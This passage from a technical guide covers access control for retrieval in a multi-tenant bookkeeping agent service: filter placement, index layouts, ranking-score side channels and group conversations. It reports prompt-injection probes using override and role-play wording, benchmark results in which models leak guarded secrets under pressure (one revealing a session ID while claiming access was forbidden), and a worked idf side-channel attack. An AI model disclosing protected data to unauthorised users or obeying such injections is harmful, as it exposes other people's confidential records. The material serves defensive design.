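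The best time to filter depends on the share of passages that pass the permission check. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) recommends filtering before the search when few passages pass, and during or after it when most do. With 400 firms of equal size, each firm owns 0.25% of the index, which clearly favours filtering first. If each firm has 2,000 passages, Dana's search then has to compare her question with only those 2,000 instead of all 800,000 in the index.

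Tests in *RACORN* (2026) support this. When 0.1% of items passed the filter, comparing the question with every permitted item was the fastest method on all five datasets, provided the database already had the list of permitted items. At that level, two methods that filter during the search found less than 3% of the true best matches (recall below 0.03).

Developers can't tell from the product alone which method a query will use. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, as one of the databases that can filter during retrieval. But Amanbayev and colleagues found that PostgreSQL often used an approximate index search for pgvector queries when an exact search would have had perfect recall at similar speed. Developers should inspect the database's query plan and test it with a small tenant.

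### How late filtering loses results

Suppose a user owns 1% of the passages, all passages are equally similar to the question, and the application fetches 25 candidates before checking permissions. The expected number of usable passages is

$$25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$$

The chance of finding none is \(0.99^{25}\), or about 78%. The agent gets no error in those cases and may tell the user that no such document exists.

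Fetching more candidates helps, but a search needs 500 of them to return an average of five usable passages, and about 44% of searches would still return fewer than five. At Dana's 0.25%, the same average requires 2,000 candidates. Another method doubles the number of candidates until enough pass the filter. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) calls this inefficient because it repeats the search.

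Real questions often retrieve more permitted passages than this calculation predicts, because they mention names that appear mainly in the user's own documents. Amanbayev and colleagues measure this effect by comparing the share of permitted passages near the question with their share of the whole index. If those shares are 5% and 1%, 25 candidates contain 1.25 permitted passages on average. The bookkeeping service may gain little from this effect because hundreds of firms have similar invoices from the same suppliers.

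Late filtering also lets forbidden text reach more parts of the system. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of queries. The danger depends on what runs between the search and the check. A second model that reorders the results, a cache or a debugging log could receive another firm's contract. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises the work behind that figure as an argument for checking permission before any learned component.

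Even a filter inside the database can leak information if the database evaluates the query on everybody's data first. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) reconstructed hidden records and approximate document text from differences in response times and ranking scores. They studied PostgreSQL's row-level security and two text search engines, and their attacks needed many flexible queries. A service can reduce this risk by limiting the queries users can send and withholding the scores. Separate indexes avoid mixing the data but cost more to run.

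### Arceo and Narsing's measurements

Arceo and Narsing created three synthetic tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, with 100 documents each. They sent 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Unfiltered search returned at least one forbidden passage in 98–100% of the probes, and filtered search returned none.

The leak rate is high partly because of the choice of questions, since a search for engineering documents will find them. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions leak. A further 90 probes used prompt injection, such as instructions to ignore the rules or pretend to have another role. Unfiltered search leaked in 56 or 72 of them, depending on where the agent's loop ran, while filtered search again leaked in none. The filter depends only on the user's identity and the document's label, so the wording made no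 difference. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies the same principle with a permission gate that never reads the request.

Filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took at least 450 milliseconds to answer. About 14 of the 19 went to a request to the authentication server, 5 to finding the tenant's store and less than 1 to evaluating the policy. A search server that verifies signed tokens itself could probably avoid most of the delay.

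The researchers also tested late filtering on larger collections. They wanted five results and fetched five times as many candidates:

| Passages in the index | Recall | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

The search returned no forbidden passages at any index size, but at 50,000 passages it also missed almost all of the right ones. Databases that applied the filter within the search kept a recall of 1.000. Neither a pilot with 100 passages nor monitoring response times would reveal the problem. Arceo and Narsing's software also checks the results after a database has filtered them, which is a sensible precaution because this second check should rarely discard anything.

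### Why the server has to enforce the filter

Filtered search also leaked nothing when the agent's loop ran on the client, the user's side of the system, but that result depends on the client calling the filtered search. If Omar modifies his copy of the application and finds an unfiltered endpoint, he can read every firm's documents again. When the server enforces the filter, he can still choose the question, but he can't change how the search runs.

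In the tests, moving the whole loop to the server increased the average response time with filtering from 3.9 to 6.9 seconds. With 25 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 4.2 to 2.6 requests a second. Arceo and Narsing attribute the delay to an extra round trip for tool calls, and they expect many services to split the work between client and server. For retrieval, the essential requirement is that every route to the index goes through the filter, so that an agent loop running elsewhere can call the search safely.

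The part of the server that applies the filter also matters. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in application code that filtered results after retrieval, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked data. With row-level filtering in PostgreSQL, no queries leaked data. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the researchers simulated, so it isn't an estimate for real services.

Besides the side channels mentioned earlier, Arceo and Narsing exclude a compromised server, an insider with access to the infrastructure, and attempts to extract the model. They also assume that the sign-in system assigns every token to the right tenant, that the database applies filters correctly, and that a document's ownership label never changes. The last assumption is reasonable for the firm that owns a contract but less realistic for the list of employees who may read it.

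### Permissions that change after indexing

Suppose Omar's manager removes him from his firm's Contracts folder at 10 a.m., and the indexing program runs at 2 a.m. each night. The index still has the old access list, so Omar can get passages from the contracts for another 16 hours. Microsoft acknowledges this limitation in its account of the customer project, and suggests indexing more often and using change notifications to start an update. The customer accepted a limited delay.

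Inherited rights make updates harder. To read `/Oregon/Portland/Data.txt` in Azure Data Lake, a file storage service, a user needs permission to pass through every folder on the path and to read the file itself. The indexing program works out who has all these permissions and stores the list with the file's passages. Changing one folder's permissions can therefore make thousands of stored lists wrong, even though nobody has edited the files.

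The 2026 preview version of Microsoft's SharePoint indexer detects permission changes on files that have their own access lists. It does not automatically detect changes that files inherit from a folder, library or site, so an administrator has to request a refresh. The data-lake indexer needs such a request even when the permissions of a single indexed file change.

Group membership can be out of date even when the labels on documents are correct. If Omar leaves the accounts group today, a search that uses yesterday's member list will still return contracts labeled "accounts" to him. Looking up his groups at each request prevents this without changing any passages.

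Rechecking permissions at the source deals with both problems. The server first uses the copied permission list to remove most forbidden passages, then checks the few that remain against the original system. This is late filtering, but it loses few results because nearly all the remaining passages should pass. The recheck can only remove documents, so if Omar gains access to a contract at noon, the contract will stay hidden from him until the copied list is next updated.

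### Current products from Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes a search service that takes the user's identity from a token and adds the permission filter itself. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes a managed knowledge base on Amazon Bedrock that filters on copied permissions and, for some sources, rechecks them live. For documents in SharePoint, they differ as follows:

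| | Azure AI Search preview | Amazon Bedrock managed knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity | A token sent with the query | An email address from the application |
| Group membership | Looked up at query time | Copied at the last sync |
| User loses access to one file | Takes effect after the next indexing run | Live check, usually current within two minutes |
| User loses access to a folder | Requires a requested refresh | Live check, usually current within two minutes |
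| Permission check fails | Error and no results | Affected documents left out |

The two-minute figure comes from AWS's *Document-level access controls*. Live checks are also available for OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence, but not for files in Amazon S3, where the customer supplies the access list. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) announced the same combination of copied permissions and live checks for another product.

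AWS warns that "ACL awareness is not authorization". Its knowledge base does not verify that the email address belongs to the person asking. If the model or the browser supplied the address, Omar could receive the payroll manager's documents. Application code must therefore take the address from the verified sign-in. Reassigning a former employee's address to someone new can also give documents to the wrong person.

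Azure's use of a token avoids that weakness, but two of its 2025 preview versions had an unsafe default. They returned every document if an application authenticated itself but did not send the user's token. Since November 2025, a query without the token returns only public documents.

Leaving out documents after a failed check protects confidentiality, but it can mislead the agent. If Dana asks whether firm 217 has any contracts with late fees, the agent could confidently answer "no" because a check failed. According to AWS, a misconfigured SharePoint connection omits documents without an explicit error. Azure doesn't return partial results, which makes the failure easier to notice. In September 2026, AWS added tools that show an indexed document's access list and test whether a given user can read it (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support for debugging*,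 2026).

Copying permissions into the index can also leave out some of the rules. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer does not support guest users or links that work for everyone in an organisation, so some people won't find documents they are allowed to read. It also ignores certain information management policies, which could expose documents those policies restrict. Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly when an application needs the full set of SharePoint permissions. This also avoids relying on an outdated copy of the permissions, but the application then depends on SharePoint for every search.

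### Files that were open but hard to find

A perfect filter still returns documents that a user has permission to open but that their owner never expected the user to find. Suppose someone at Omar's firm saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all employees can read. Nobody noticed it for years because people had to know where to look to find it. When Omar asks the agent what his colleagues earn, it finds the spreadsheet. This meets the secure-retrieval condition because the spreadsheet is relevant and the access list permits Omar to read it.

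Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes this problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's files with the user's existing permissions. Common causes include groups that contain every employee, anonymous links, and folders with a wider audience than the library around them. The article cites a finding by Concentric AI, a data security company, that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation was overshared. Concentric sells products that address oversharing, and the figure depends on how it defines the term, but the causes are familiar. Microsoft (2025) also says that internal oversharing can delay Copilot deployments.

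The direct remedy is to correct the permissions. Microsoft offers reports that show how many people can open a site's content, and administrators can ask site owners to review the access. They can also restrict a site to a named group, which limits both direct access and what Copilot shows. Correcting permissions takes time in an organisation with millions of files, so Microsoft also provides Restricted Content Discovery, which limits what Copilot and company-wide search bring up. Microsoft (2026) announced improvements to it in July.

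Encryption can help protect the most sensitive files. Microsoft says that Copilot generally cannot read an unopened document if its author has encrypted it with individually chosen permissions. But relying on authors to label sensitive files would leave an unlabeled salary spreadsheet exposed if somebody saved it in the wrong place.

The bookkeeping service can start with a smaller index by letting each firm choose the folders its agents may search. Access lists still apply within those folders, so a passage must be open both to Omar and to the agent working for him, as under the intersection rule for credentials. A salary spreadsheet in a forgotten folder stays out of the index until someone at the firm decides to include that folder, which gives them a reason to check beforehand who can read it.

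## Shared, partitioned and separate indexes compared

A service can keep every firm's passages in one index and filter each search, give each firm its own partition, or run a separate index for each firm on that firm's own servers. The choice affects speed, cost, and how much data a programming mistake exposes.

### What a forgotten filter exposes

Suppose each of the 400 firms has 50,000 private passages, and a developer adds a search function without the filter that limits it to the current firm. In a shared index, the function searches all 20 million passages. Arceo and Narsing found that unfiltered searches like this returned another tenant's text in nearly every probe for it.

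With a partition per firm, the code has to name a partition. If it omits the name, some databases may return an error and others may search every partition, which is as bad as the shared index. Developers should test how their database handles a missing name. If the code names the wrong partition, it exposes one firm's 50,000 passages.

The word "partition" also refers to weaker arrangements in some products. *RedMem-Store* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vector database Milvus distributes tenants over a fixed number of physical partitions. Several tenants can share a partition, so the query still needs a filter.

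A separate index contains only one firm's passages. The code could reach another firm's passages only by connecting to the wrong server address with a credential that works there. If one service account can open all 400 indexes, using the wrong address is enough to reach another firm's passages.

All three layouts still need filters within a firm. If the code doesn't check Omar's groups, he can find his own firm's payroll in any of the three.

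| | Shared index with filters | Partition per firm | Separate index per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten firm filter | Exposes all firms | Causes an error or exposes all firms, depending on the product | Exposes no other firm |
| Storage | One copy of each passage | One copy, plus some overhead per partition | One copy, plus a database installation per firm |
| Memory | One index for everyone | Mostly active firms, if the database can unload the others | Every running server |
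| Query time | Can grow with other firms' data | Depends mainly on the firm's own data | Depends on the firm's own data |
| Recall | Can fall for small firms | No loss from the firm filter | No loss from the firm filter |
| Updates | One index to maintain | Many small indexes in one system | Many systems to maintain |
| Deleting a firm | Remove its passages and clean up the index | Delete the partition | Delete the index and its key |
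| Encryption key | Usually one for all firms | One per firm, if the product allows it | One per firm |
| One very large firm | Can slow everybody | Competes for processors and memory | Affects only itself |

### Speed and memory

*Curator* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the layouts with a million images and 1,000 tenants. Separate indexes were on average 37.2 times faster than a filtered shared index but used 10.1 times the memory.

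Neither figure applies directly to the bookkeeping service. About 13 tenants could access the average image, and each tenant's index held its own copy, which explains most of the extra memory. A firm's invoices belong to that firm alone, so separate indexes would not duplicate them. The filtered index also checked permissions during the search. A database that selects the permitted passages first should do better for small tenants.

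Curator, the researchers' own index, groups similar vectors in one tree that all tenants share. Each tenant's searches follow only the branches that contain its vectors. This made Curator 8 to 55 times faster than the filtered indexes and required little extra memory, but it was still 3.3 to 4.7 times slower than separate graph indexes.

The same study tested whether one tenant's growth slows the others. The researchers added vectors to the system but kept the number each tenant could read constant. Searches of the filtered indexes became much slower, while searches of Curator and the separate indexes stayed about as fast.

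Tian and colleagues found a similar effect at a far larger scale. They used the vector database Qdrant to study the memory store of Xiaohongshu, a social network with 400 million users. When they ran the same users' searches as the shared collection grew from 400,000 to 400 million users, the data read per search rose about 25-fold, from 566 KB to 14 MB. Qdrant's recommended tenant settings were on, which keep each tenant's vectors together within a segment of the collection. But a large collection has many segments, and each search has to check all of them.

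Giving every user a separate Qdrant collection failed for a different reason. Each collection has its own files and indexes, however little it contains. For users with ten memories or fewer, the collections took up 8,327 times as much space as the data. One machine could not create more than about 10,000 collections because it ran out of file handles.

For users with more than 500 memories, the overhead fell to about 12 times. A firm with 50,000 passages should have much less overhead, and 400 collections are far below the limit, so one collection per firm looks practical. Giving each of the service's 10,000 users a collection for their agents' memories would reach the limit of a single machine.

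Tian and colleagues instead built RedMem-Store, which gives each user a "virtual collection". A 32-byte entry in memory records where the user's data begins, and a search reads only the disk pages that contain that data. In tests with between 400,000 and 400 million users, 99% of searches finished within about 1.1 milliseconds. The company, which employs most of the researchers, cut the hardware cost of its memory service by more than 90%.

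This design separates users only in software. Small collections share disk pages, so a bug in the storage engine could return another user's data, as happened in Cloudflare's model server.

Idle partitions do not have to occupy expensive memory. *Vector Search for the Future* (2026) describes two products, Zilliz Cloud and TurboPuffer, that keep recently used data in memory and the rest on cheaper storage. If a firm does its books once a month, its partition would cost little to store between uses, though the first search each month would probably be slower.

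### Recall, updates and deletion

Das, Devadkar and Godbole (2026), in *Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates*, estimate how many candidates a graph search with late filtering must collect to find 95% of the \(k\) best permitted passages:

$$L = \frac{1.25\,k}{\sigma}$$

Here \(\sigma\) is the fraction of passages near the question that the user is permitted to read. If Dana wants the ten best passages and her firm owns 0.25% of those nearby, the search has to collect about 4,000 candidates.

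Adding a tax library of 2 million passages that everyone may read would not help much. Dana could then read 9.3% of the index, but a question about a supplier contract would still retrieve passages from 400 firms' contracts, of which she can read only about 0.25%. In a partition that contains only her firm's passages, the firm filter discards nothing.

Adding documents also affects recall slightly. When Das and colleagues inserted 60,000 vectors into a shared graph, recall fell from 99.44% with batches of 1,000 to 99.01% with batches of 20,000. For most services, delays matter more than this loss. If one firm uploads a large archive, another firm's new contract may have to wait before the database adds it to the graph. In the researchers' test, setting a maximum wait for each tenant eliminated missed deadlines for the tenants with the strictest limits.

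Deletion is easier with partitions. If firm 217 leaves the service, the service can delete the files in that firm's partition. In a shared index, the firm's vectors could remain for some time. Jin and colleagues explain that a common type of graph index only marks a vector as deleted, and its data stays in place until a new vector overwrites it. The service would have to rebuild or compact the index to be sure the firm's vectors were gone.

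Giving each firm its own encryption key goes further, because destroying the key also makes the firm's backups unreadable. Separate keys are hard to use in a shared graph, where one search may pass through many firms' vectors and has to read each one it reaches.

### Copying the tax library or searching it separately

If every firm's partition must contain everything its users may read, the tax library has to be copied into all 400 partitions. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes 4,096 bytes at full precision, or 512 bytes if the database compresses each number to 4 bits, as RedMem-Store does. The totals below leave out the text and the links between vectors.

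| Arrangement | Passages stored | Full-precision vectors | Compressed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 private partitions and one library | 20 million + 2 million = 22 million | 90 GB | 11 GB |
| A copy of the library in every partition | 400 × 2.05 million = 820 million | 3.4 TB | 420 GB |

Copying the library into each firm's partition takes 37 times as much space, and the library makes up almost 98% of each partition. Every correction to the library also requires 400 updates. If one fails, that firm's agents will keep quoting the old tax rule.

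The alternative is to search the firm's partition and the library separately, then merge the results:

```python
def find_passages(session, question):
    vector = embed(question)
    private = index.search(
        partition=session.firm_id,
        groups=current_groups(session.user_id, session.firm_id),
        vector=vector,
        limit=5,
    )
    library = index.search(
        partition="tax-library", vector=vector, limit=5
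    )
    return sorted(private + library, key=lambda p: p.distance)[:5]
```

Five results from each partition's search are enough to find the top five overall. A passage in the overall top five has at most four better ones, so it must also be in the top five of its own partition. Approximate searches can still miss passages, as they can in a single index. Both partitions must use the same embedding model, or their distances will not be comparable.

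Two searches take more work than one, but much less than twice the number of passages would suggest. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, model the cost of a graph search as proportional to the logarithm of the number of vectors, for a given search depth. Under that model, the two searches cost

$$\frac{\log 2{,}000{,}000 + \log 50{,}000}{\log 2{,}050{,}000} \approx 1.74$$

times as much as one search of a combined partition. A model with a fixed cost per search would put the figure closer to 2. The searches can run at the same time, so Dana waits only for the slower one. Saving 97% of the storage seems well worth the extra work.

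Keyword scores are harder to merge because they depend on how common each word is in its collection. If "VAT" appears in half of the library's passages but only 50 of a firm's 50,000, it carries about ten times as much weight in the private search, and private passages will rank above better ones from the library.

Reciprocal rank fusion combines ranked lists without comparing their scores. It gives each result a new score of \(1/(c + \text{rank})\), where \(c\) is a constant. RedMem-Store uses it to combine a keyword ranking and a vector ranking of the same user's memories. The method works less well for a firm's passages and a library, which have no passages in common, because it would alternate between the two lists and put the best library passage first or second even if it had nothing to do with the question. Using the same word statistics for both collections makes their scores more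 comparable, but those statistics must not come from other firms' private documents.

### What ranking scores reveal

Keyword search usually gives rare words more weight, using the inverse document frequency

$$\text{idf} = \log\frac{N}{n}$$

where \(N\) is the number of documents and \(n\) is the number that contain the word. If the database counts documents from all tenants, each tenant's scores depend on text that the tenant may not read. A filter that removes forbidden documents from the results doesn't change this.

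Büttcher and Clarke's 2005 paper *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* showed how, on a computer whose users share one search index, a user could count the files containing a chosen word without permission to read them. The same method would work in a shared index of 22 million passages.

Suppose Omar wants to know whether other firms' documents mention a confidential project called Larkspur. He uploads four one-word documents, which he is allowed to search. Two contain the same invented word, one contains a different invented word, and one contains "Larkspur". He searches for each word and looks at the score of his own document. All four documents are the same length, so the scores differ only in their idf, which the table gives using base-2 logarithms.

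| Word | Documents containing it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word in one document | 1 | 24.39 |
| Invented word in two documents | 2 | 23.39 |
| Larkspur | Unknown | 21.39 |

Doubling the number of documents that contain a word lowers its score by 1. "Larkspur" scores 3 points below the unique word, which appears in only one document, so "Larkspur" appears in \(2^3 = 8\) documents. One of them is Omar's, so he can infer that seven belong to other people, even though every filter has worked and he has not seen a forbidden document.

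Hiding the scores makes the attack slower but does not stop it. Omar can upload many documents with an invented word, search for that word together with "Larkspur", and see which of his documents comes first. He can narrow down how many documents contain "Larkspur" by changing the number he uploads. Büttcher and Clarke calculated that a user who could create 2,000 files could narrow the count for a word found in 11,000 files to between 10,990 and 11,111. If the search engine also ranks phrases, an attacker can extend a known phrase one word at a time and eventually recover the whole text.

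In 2017, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues showed in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* that the leak affected real products. They set up Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, with its recommended tenant filter. When one tenant added documents containing a word, the score of another tenant's document with that word fell. In controlled experiments, the attack also worked on live services, including GitHub. They estimated that an attacker with 191 free GitHub accounts could recover the six unknown digits of a stored credit card number in under a day. These services may have changed since.

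Calculating the statistics only from documents that the user may read closes this leak. Büttcher and Clarke built a search engine that did this. It was 54% to 74% slower when the user could read every file, but faster than filtering afterwards when the user could read only a small share, because it had fewer documents to score. RedMem-Store also keeps separate word statistics for each user. A partition prevents the leak only if the database calculates its statistics within that partition, so developers need to check whether their product does this.

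Wang and colleagues propose taking word frequencies from public data instead. The tax library is an obvious source for the bookkeeping service, and using its frequencies would also make private and library scores easier to merge. A supplier's name that isn't in the library would count as very rare, which is probably right for a name.

Vector scores do not have this weakness, because the exact distance between a question and a passage depends only on their two vectors. Other tenants' documents can still affect how long a search takes and which passages an approximate search finds. Some compression methods are also fitted to the whole collection, which would make distances computed from the compressed vectors depend slightly on every tenant's data. RedMem-Store instead compresses each vector independently.

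The known attacks on vector indexes mostly assume an attacker with more access than Omar has. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) considers an attacker on the server who sees which encrypted records each search returns. Records that often appear together are probably about similar subjects, so the attacker can learn how the collection is organised. *Onyx* (2026) warns that the pattern of disk reads can reveal which vectors a search fetched, even from an encrypted index. A separate key for each firm would not hide these patterns from the company that operates the servers.

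### Permissions that overlap within a firm

Giving every user a separate index would remove the need for permission filters even within a firm, but it would store each passage once for every person who may read it. The 10,000 users average 25 per firm. If each can read 40,000 of their firm's 50,000 passages, their indexes would hold 400 million passages instead of 20 million, 20 times as many. Making one document readable by everyone in a firm would require updating 25 indexes.

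Zhong and colleagues measured this overhead with a million passages from Wikipedia and four sets of artificial permissions for 1,000 users. Users had roles, such as "accounts" or "management", and each role gave access to certain documents.

| Permissions | Average share a user can read | Storage with one partition per role | Storage with one per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
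| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Business roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Business roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

A partition for each combination of roles was fastest, but less than twice as fast as a partition for each role. HoneyBee is a compromise that copies only the documents for which duplication saves the most search time. With hierarchical permissions, it was up to six times faster than PostgreSQL's row-level security and used 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage, because few groups of documents had the same readers.

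Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, start by dividing the documents into smaller blocks, each containing documents with exactly the same permitted roles. Omar's firm might have one block for all employees, one for accounts and management, and one for payroll staff. If Omar works in accounts, his search covers only the first two blocks, and no documents need to be copied.

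Many combinations of roles produce many small blocks, so the system copies or merges some of them within a storage limit. It scans every vector in blocks of fewer than about 3,000, which is faster than using a graph at that size. Merged blocks can contain forbidden documents, so they still need a filter. The system searches the fully permitted blocks first and searches a mixed block further only if it might contain a closer match. In tests where each search used a single role, the version that is faster to build answered 8 to 33 times as many searches per second as HoneyBee. These tests also used artificial permissions.

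Han and colleagues also argue that partitions handle policy changes better, because removing a role's vectors from one large graph can break the graph's links and force a rebuild. That is a good argument when documents leave the index. But when a user loses permission to read a document that stays in the index, a filtered index only needs a new label, whereas a partitioned one may have to move the document to another block.

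### When each layout is the best choice

A shared index with filters works best when users can read much of the collection and their permissions overlap or change often, as in a company with one large document collection and thousands of employees. In the last row of the HoneyBee table, row-level security was nearly as fast as a separate partition for each role, and the partitions took seven times the storage. A shared index needs a filter that no query can bypass and word statistics that exclude documents the user may not read.

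One partition per tenant suits a service with hundreds or a few thousand tenants, where almost every document belongs to one tenant. The bookkeeping service, for example, can keep 400 private partitions and one tax library, with filters for groups inside each firm. A search that names no partition should fail. If Dana chooses to compare two clients, the application searches both partitions and merges the results. Comparing all twelve clients would require searching twelve private partitions, but her session should rarely have that scope.

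A separate index is justified when a firm must control its own encryption key, when a contract or law requires dedicated servers, or when one firm is so large that it would slow the rest. The drawback is having to upgrade, monitor and back up as many as 400 databases, most of them idle much of the time.

These layouts can also coexist. Qdrant can move its largest tenants to dedicated parts of a collection, and Arceo and Narsing's software supports shared and per-tenant installations side by side. The bookkeeping service could therefore offer separate indexes to the few firms that need them. Application code must then look up the location of each firm's index in a table, and a wrong entry could send one firm's searches to another firm's documents. Using a different credential for each index would make such a search fail.

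## Agents that serve several people in one conversation

Separate instances and partitions keep Dana's data away from Omar, but some applications deliberately put both users in the same conversation. Assistants in team channels, shared project agents and meeting assistants all produce answers that several people read.

Suppose firm 217 and Omar's firm share a warehouse, and Dana and Omar open a channel with the bookkeeping agent to divide the costs. If Dana asks about firm 217's spending and the agent searches with her delegated token, every permission check passes, but Omar can read the answer too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent uses a chief financial officer's permissions to answer questions in a channel and discloses salaries that other members aren't allowed to see. OAuth has no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that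 everyone in a channel shares.

### One user role for several speakers

Chat models receive text under labelled roles, usually one for the developer's instructions, one for the user and one for the model's replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the interfaces they tested have no separate roles for different users, and that training data normally contains only one user. An application that serves Dana and Omar together has to put both their messages under the same role and write their names into the text.

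If one user types a line that imitates the label on another user's messages, the model may attribute the line to the wrong person. The application should remove such imitations, and tool calls still need the speaker's verified identity. Yang and colleagues tried marking speakers with "says", a colon and XML tags, and the choice made little difference to how well models protected information.

### How well 26 models kept a secret in a group

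The same researchers built Muses-Bench, a set of tests for agents with several users. Its access-control task has 216 scenarios. In each, the agent guards a resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Simulated users then ask for the contents over up to ten rounds. In three quarters of the scenarios, some users falsely claim permission, apply pressure or play a role.

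The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users who got nothing secret, and the utility score is the percentage of authorised users who got what they asked for. These are some of the results:

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

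Only GPT-5.2 leaked nothing, and it failed to serve about four in ten authorised users. Most models also got worse as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and it leaked in 36% of its conversations. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed a secret session ID while insisting that access to the vault was forbidden.

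Yang and colleagues also reran the scenarios on four models with only one person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78 to 90, but GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68. GPT-5.2's perfect score therefore depended on who else was in the conversation, which makes it a poor basis for access control.

In all of these tests, the secret was already in the model's context. A channel agent is in the same situation whenever it reads a document that some members are not allowed to see.

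### Reading only what everyone present may read

The simplest way to avoid this is to let the agent read an item only if every person who will see its answer may read that item. If \(V\) is the set of people in the conversation and \(P(v)\) is everything person \(v\) may read, the agent may read

$$\bigcap_{v \in V} P(v)$$

Dana and Omar have access to only a few of the same items. The table also includes Ines, an insurance broker who joins the channel later.

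| Item | Dana | Omar | Ines | Agent with Dana and Omar | Agent with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warehouse insurance policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warehouse lease | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Firm 217's invoices | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Invoices of Omar's firm | No | Yes | No | No | No |

If Dana asks in the channel what firm 217 spent on repairs, the agent can't look it up there, even though she is entitled to know. It can offer to answer in a private conversation, where she is the only reader. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of personal agents in social networks, includes a similar prompt instructing agents to apply the most restrictive recipient's rule to group messages and to send a private message if in doubt. The bookkeeping service should apply its rule in code, before the search.

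*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* applies the intersection to things people say. The system labels each remembered fact with the people present when it was recorded, and the agent can use the fact later only if everyone in the new conversation belongs to that group. The system labels a summary of several facts with the intersection of their groups. The owner can approve a further audience, but separate approvals do not combine. If the owner approves a note for Dana alone and later for Omar alone, the agent still can't mention it when both are present.

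In a test on 10,000 artificial conversation histories, none of the 200,000 contexts built this way contained a forbidden fact, while 82% of contexts from an unfiltered search did. The labelled memory also retrieved 97% of the relevant facts the audience was entitled to, compared with 74% for a memory confined to each session and 67% for the unfiltered search. Filtering improved retrieval because the agent received only five facts, and other people's facts no longer took up any of those places.

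The guarantee depends on knowing who is present. A meeting assistant may have only a phone number for someone who dials in. If it can't match the number to a person, the system allows only public items. This is safe, but one unidentified caller can make the assistant nearly useless for the rest of the meeting.

### When someone joins later

Suppose Ines joins the warehouse channel on Thursday. From then on, the agent's searches leave out the lease, but text from the lease may remain in three places:

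1. Earlier messages in the channel may state the rent. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) notes that a new member of a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, can see what people wrote before.
2. The agent's context may still hold clauses that it read on Wednesday and never posted.
3. Its saved summary of the discussion may mention the rent.

*CoSec* (2026), a benchmark for agents in communities, uses the rule that broadening a collaboration does not by itself authorise disclosing previously protected information. The bookkeeping service could follow this rule by hiding earlier messages from new members, or by opening a new channel for all three. If Dana and Omar want Ines to see the history, the application can first show them which messages used information from the lease.

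Application code should check the context and the summary before every model call. It should rebuild the context from items that all current members may read, rather than add new text to Wednesday's context. It should also check the membership again just before posting, because Ines might join while the model is writing an answer meant for two people.

If Ines leaves, the lease becomes available again. Similarly, the audience for a meeting transcript is the people who attended, so sending it to everyone invited requires a separate decision.

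### A private instance for each person, with a broker

Dana and Omar can also keep their own agent instances and exchange only selected items through a broker, a program between the instances that checks every transfer. If Omar needs to know what firm 217 paid for roof repairs, the exchange could run like this:

1. Omar's instance sends the question to the broker, which passes it to Dana's instance.
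2. Dana's instance finds the invoice with her token and drafts the answer "€3,100".
3. The broker shows Dana the exact text and the name of the recipient.
4. She approves it, and the broker delivers the figure to Omar's instance and records the transfer.

Dana's approval covers this figure and this recipient. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) defines permission the same way, so approval for one recipient does not cover anyone else the value could reach through a chain of agents. Before Omar's instance can pass the figure to Ines, the broker has to request Dana's approval again, though it can't stop Omar from telling Ines himself.

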